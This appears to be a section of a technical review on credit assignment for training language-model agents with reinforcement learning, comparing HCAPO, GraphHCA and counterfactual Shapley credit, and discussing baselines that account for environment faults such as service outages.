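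HCAPO also differs from the theory in how it uses hindsight. It compares an action's hindsight probability with those of the other steps in the attempt, while the theory compares it with the same action's probability before the outcome was known. Suppose a routine action has probability 0.95 with or without hindsight, while hindsight raises the probability of a decisive action from 0.1 to 0.3. Their true ratios are 1 and 3, but HCAPO scores the routine action higher because 0.95 is greater than 0.3. In a failed attempt, the reward is zero, so multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero. If an outage ruins an attempt after 149 good steps, hindsight does not help distinguish those steps from bad ones.

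The second method avoids the extra scoring by assuming that each action has only one possible result. In that case, as Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, point out, the chance of success after an action is simply the value of the next state. The hindsight ratio becomes $V(s')/V(s)$, and its logarithm,

$$\log V(s')-\log V(s),$$

is the credit for the step. To estimate the values, GraphHCA merges the attempts in a group into a graph in which identical states share a node, and works backwards from the successes and failures. This takes 0.06% of the time for a training update. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, success rose from GRPO's 71.1% to 95.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.1% to 81.3% on WebShop.

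In a random environment, the next state depends on both the agent's action and luck, but the formula credits both to the action. Because of the logarithm, this error does not simply average out, and a worse action can score higher than a better one. Suppose one action always leads to a state with a 0.5 chance of success. Another calls a service that is down 20% of the time, and it succeeds with probability 0.8 when the service is up and never when it is down. The second action is better because it succeeds 64% of the time overall. But GraphHCA replaces a value of zero with 0.01 to keep the logarithm finite, so the average of $\log V(s')$ is −1.10 for the second action and −0.69 for the first.

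More attempts would not correct this preference for the safer but worse action. GraphHCA also includes GRPO's credit for the whole attempt, which favours the better action. But if the agent tried both actions equally often in a very large group, the two terms would nearly cancel. Zhu and colleagues state the assumption, which may cause few problems in a simulated household but is a poor fit for tools that time out. The general hindsight ratio does not require it, and Tan and colleagues do not state such an assumption for HCAPO.

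### A test that separates skill from luck

Hindsight can also fail because the end of an attempt may not show how the agent got there. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim built a 100-step task called SkillLuck to test this weakness. The first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides whether the agent gets a reward of about 1, and its later actions have no effect. The best policy is to choose the skill branch and then the right last action. Both branches end with the same observation, so a method that conditions on the final state cannot tell them apart, and hindsight credit assignment failed even without added noise.

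Their own method replays an attempt with some of its actions redrawn from the policy. Let $f(Z)$ be the original reward minus the reward of a replay in which the actions in the set $Z$ are redrawn. The credit for the action at step $t$ is its *Shapley value*, a way of dividing a joint result that comes from game theory:

$$\phi_t=\sum_{Z\not\ni t}\frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\bigl[f(Z\cup\{t\})-f(Z)\bigr].$$

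The credit for action $t$ is the average effect of also redrawing it, taken over all the sets of other actions that might be redrawn. The credits add up to the original reward minus the reward of a replay with every action redrawn, which serves as the baseline. Calculating all the sets would be impossible for 100 actions, so in SkillLuck the method sampled one set per attempt, which doubled the number of environment steps.

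Without noise, several older methods did as well as the new method or better. The researchers then added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the reward at every step. This adds up to a standard deviation of nearly 30 over a whole attempt, while the two branches differ by only about 0.5 in expected reward. With this noise, the new method succeeded more often over 50 runs than all ten alternatives, including PPO, REINFORCE and counterfactual credit assignment. In a related task where only the first of 100 actions mattered, it succeeded in every run, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

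These are tiny tasks with two possible actions per step, and the method needs a simulator that it can restart from the same state. The replay cancels noise by reusing the original random events, but only at steps where both the state and the action match the original. A language-model agent's state includes its whole history, so after the first changed action the replay would never match again and would redraw all later events. The comparison would then be about as noisy as one between independent continuations. One way to avoid this would be to match events by tool and resource, as in the trials with shared schedules.

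### What agent training could condition on

Developers already have much of the information that a baseline could use to account for the environment's behaviour. Whether they can use it safely depends on when its values were set and whether the agent could have changed them.

| Information | Can the agent influence it? | Safe use |
|---|---|---|
| Fault schedule drawn before the attempt | No | Baseline for every step |
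| Log of faults that the agent's calls met | Yes, through the calls it makes | Baseline for steps after each fault |
| Version of a website when the attempt starts | No | Baseline for every step |
| Pages the agent opened | Yes | Baseline for steps after it opened them |
| Simulated customer's goal and persona | No | Baseline for every step |
| Customer's later messages | Yes | Baseline for steps after each message |
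| Load on the servers from other users | No | Baseline for every step |

For the entries that the agent can influence, a correction after each event is also possible if the developers know the probabilities.

A baseline helps more when the information it uses strongly predicts the reward. Suppose half the simulated customers are easy and half are hard, and the agent succeeds with 70% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. The type of customer then explains only 0.01 of the total variance of 0.24, or about 4%, while the outage in the service example explains a third. Developers should therefore start with events that usually decide the result, such as a long outage of a tool the task requires.

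The simplest method is to compare each attempt only with others that met the same conditions, but groups of eight are too small for this. If the service is down 20% of the time, in 34% of groups exactly one attempt meets an outage and has no other to be compared with. Developers could instead estimate the average effect of an outage from many tasks at once. In the service example, an outage lowers the expected reward by 0.625. If they estimated the effect at 0.5 and got the overall average right, the baselines would be 0.85 without an outage and 0.35 with one. The average squared advantage would then be 0.1275, almost as low as the 0.125 with the exact values. The error cannot bias the update as long as the estimate does not use the attempt's own reward.

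Two language-agent trials have used simple baselines that take the environment's behaviour into account. NoisyAgent uses separate averages for clean and noisy attempts, so its baseline depends on a recorded feature of the environment. Its reported gains also reflect practice with faults, so they do not show how much the separate averages contributed. Sakib's shared schedules go further, because each group's average is specific to one schedule, and the comparison with separate schedules isolates the effect of sharing. Developers who can observe the environment but not control it would need a baseline fitted to the recorded events of attempts that met different faults, and neither trial fitted one.
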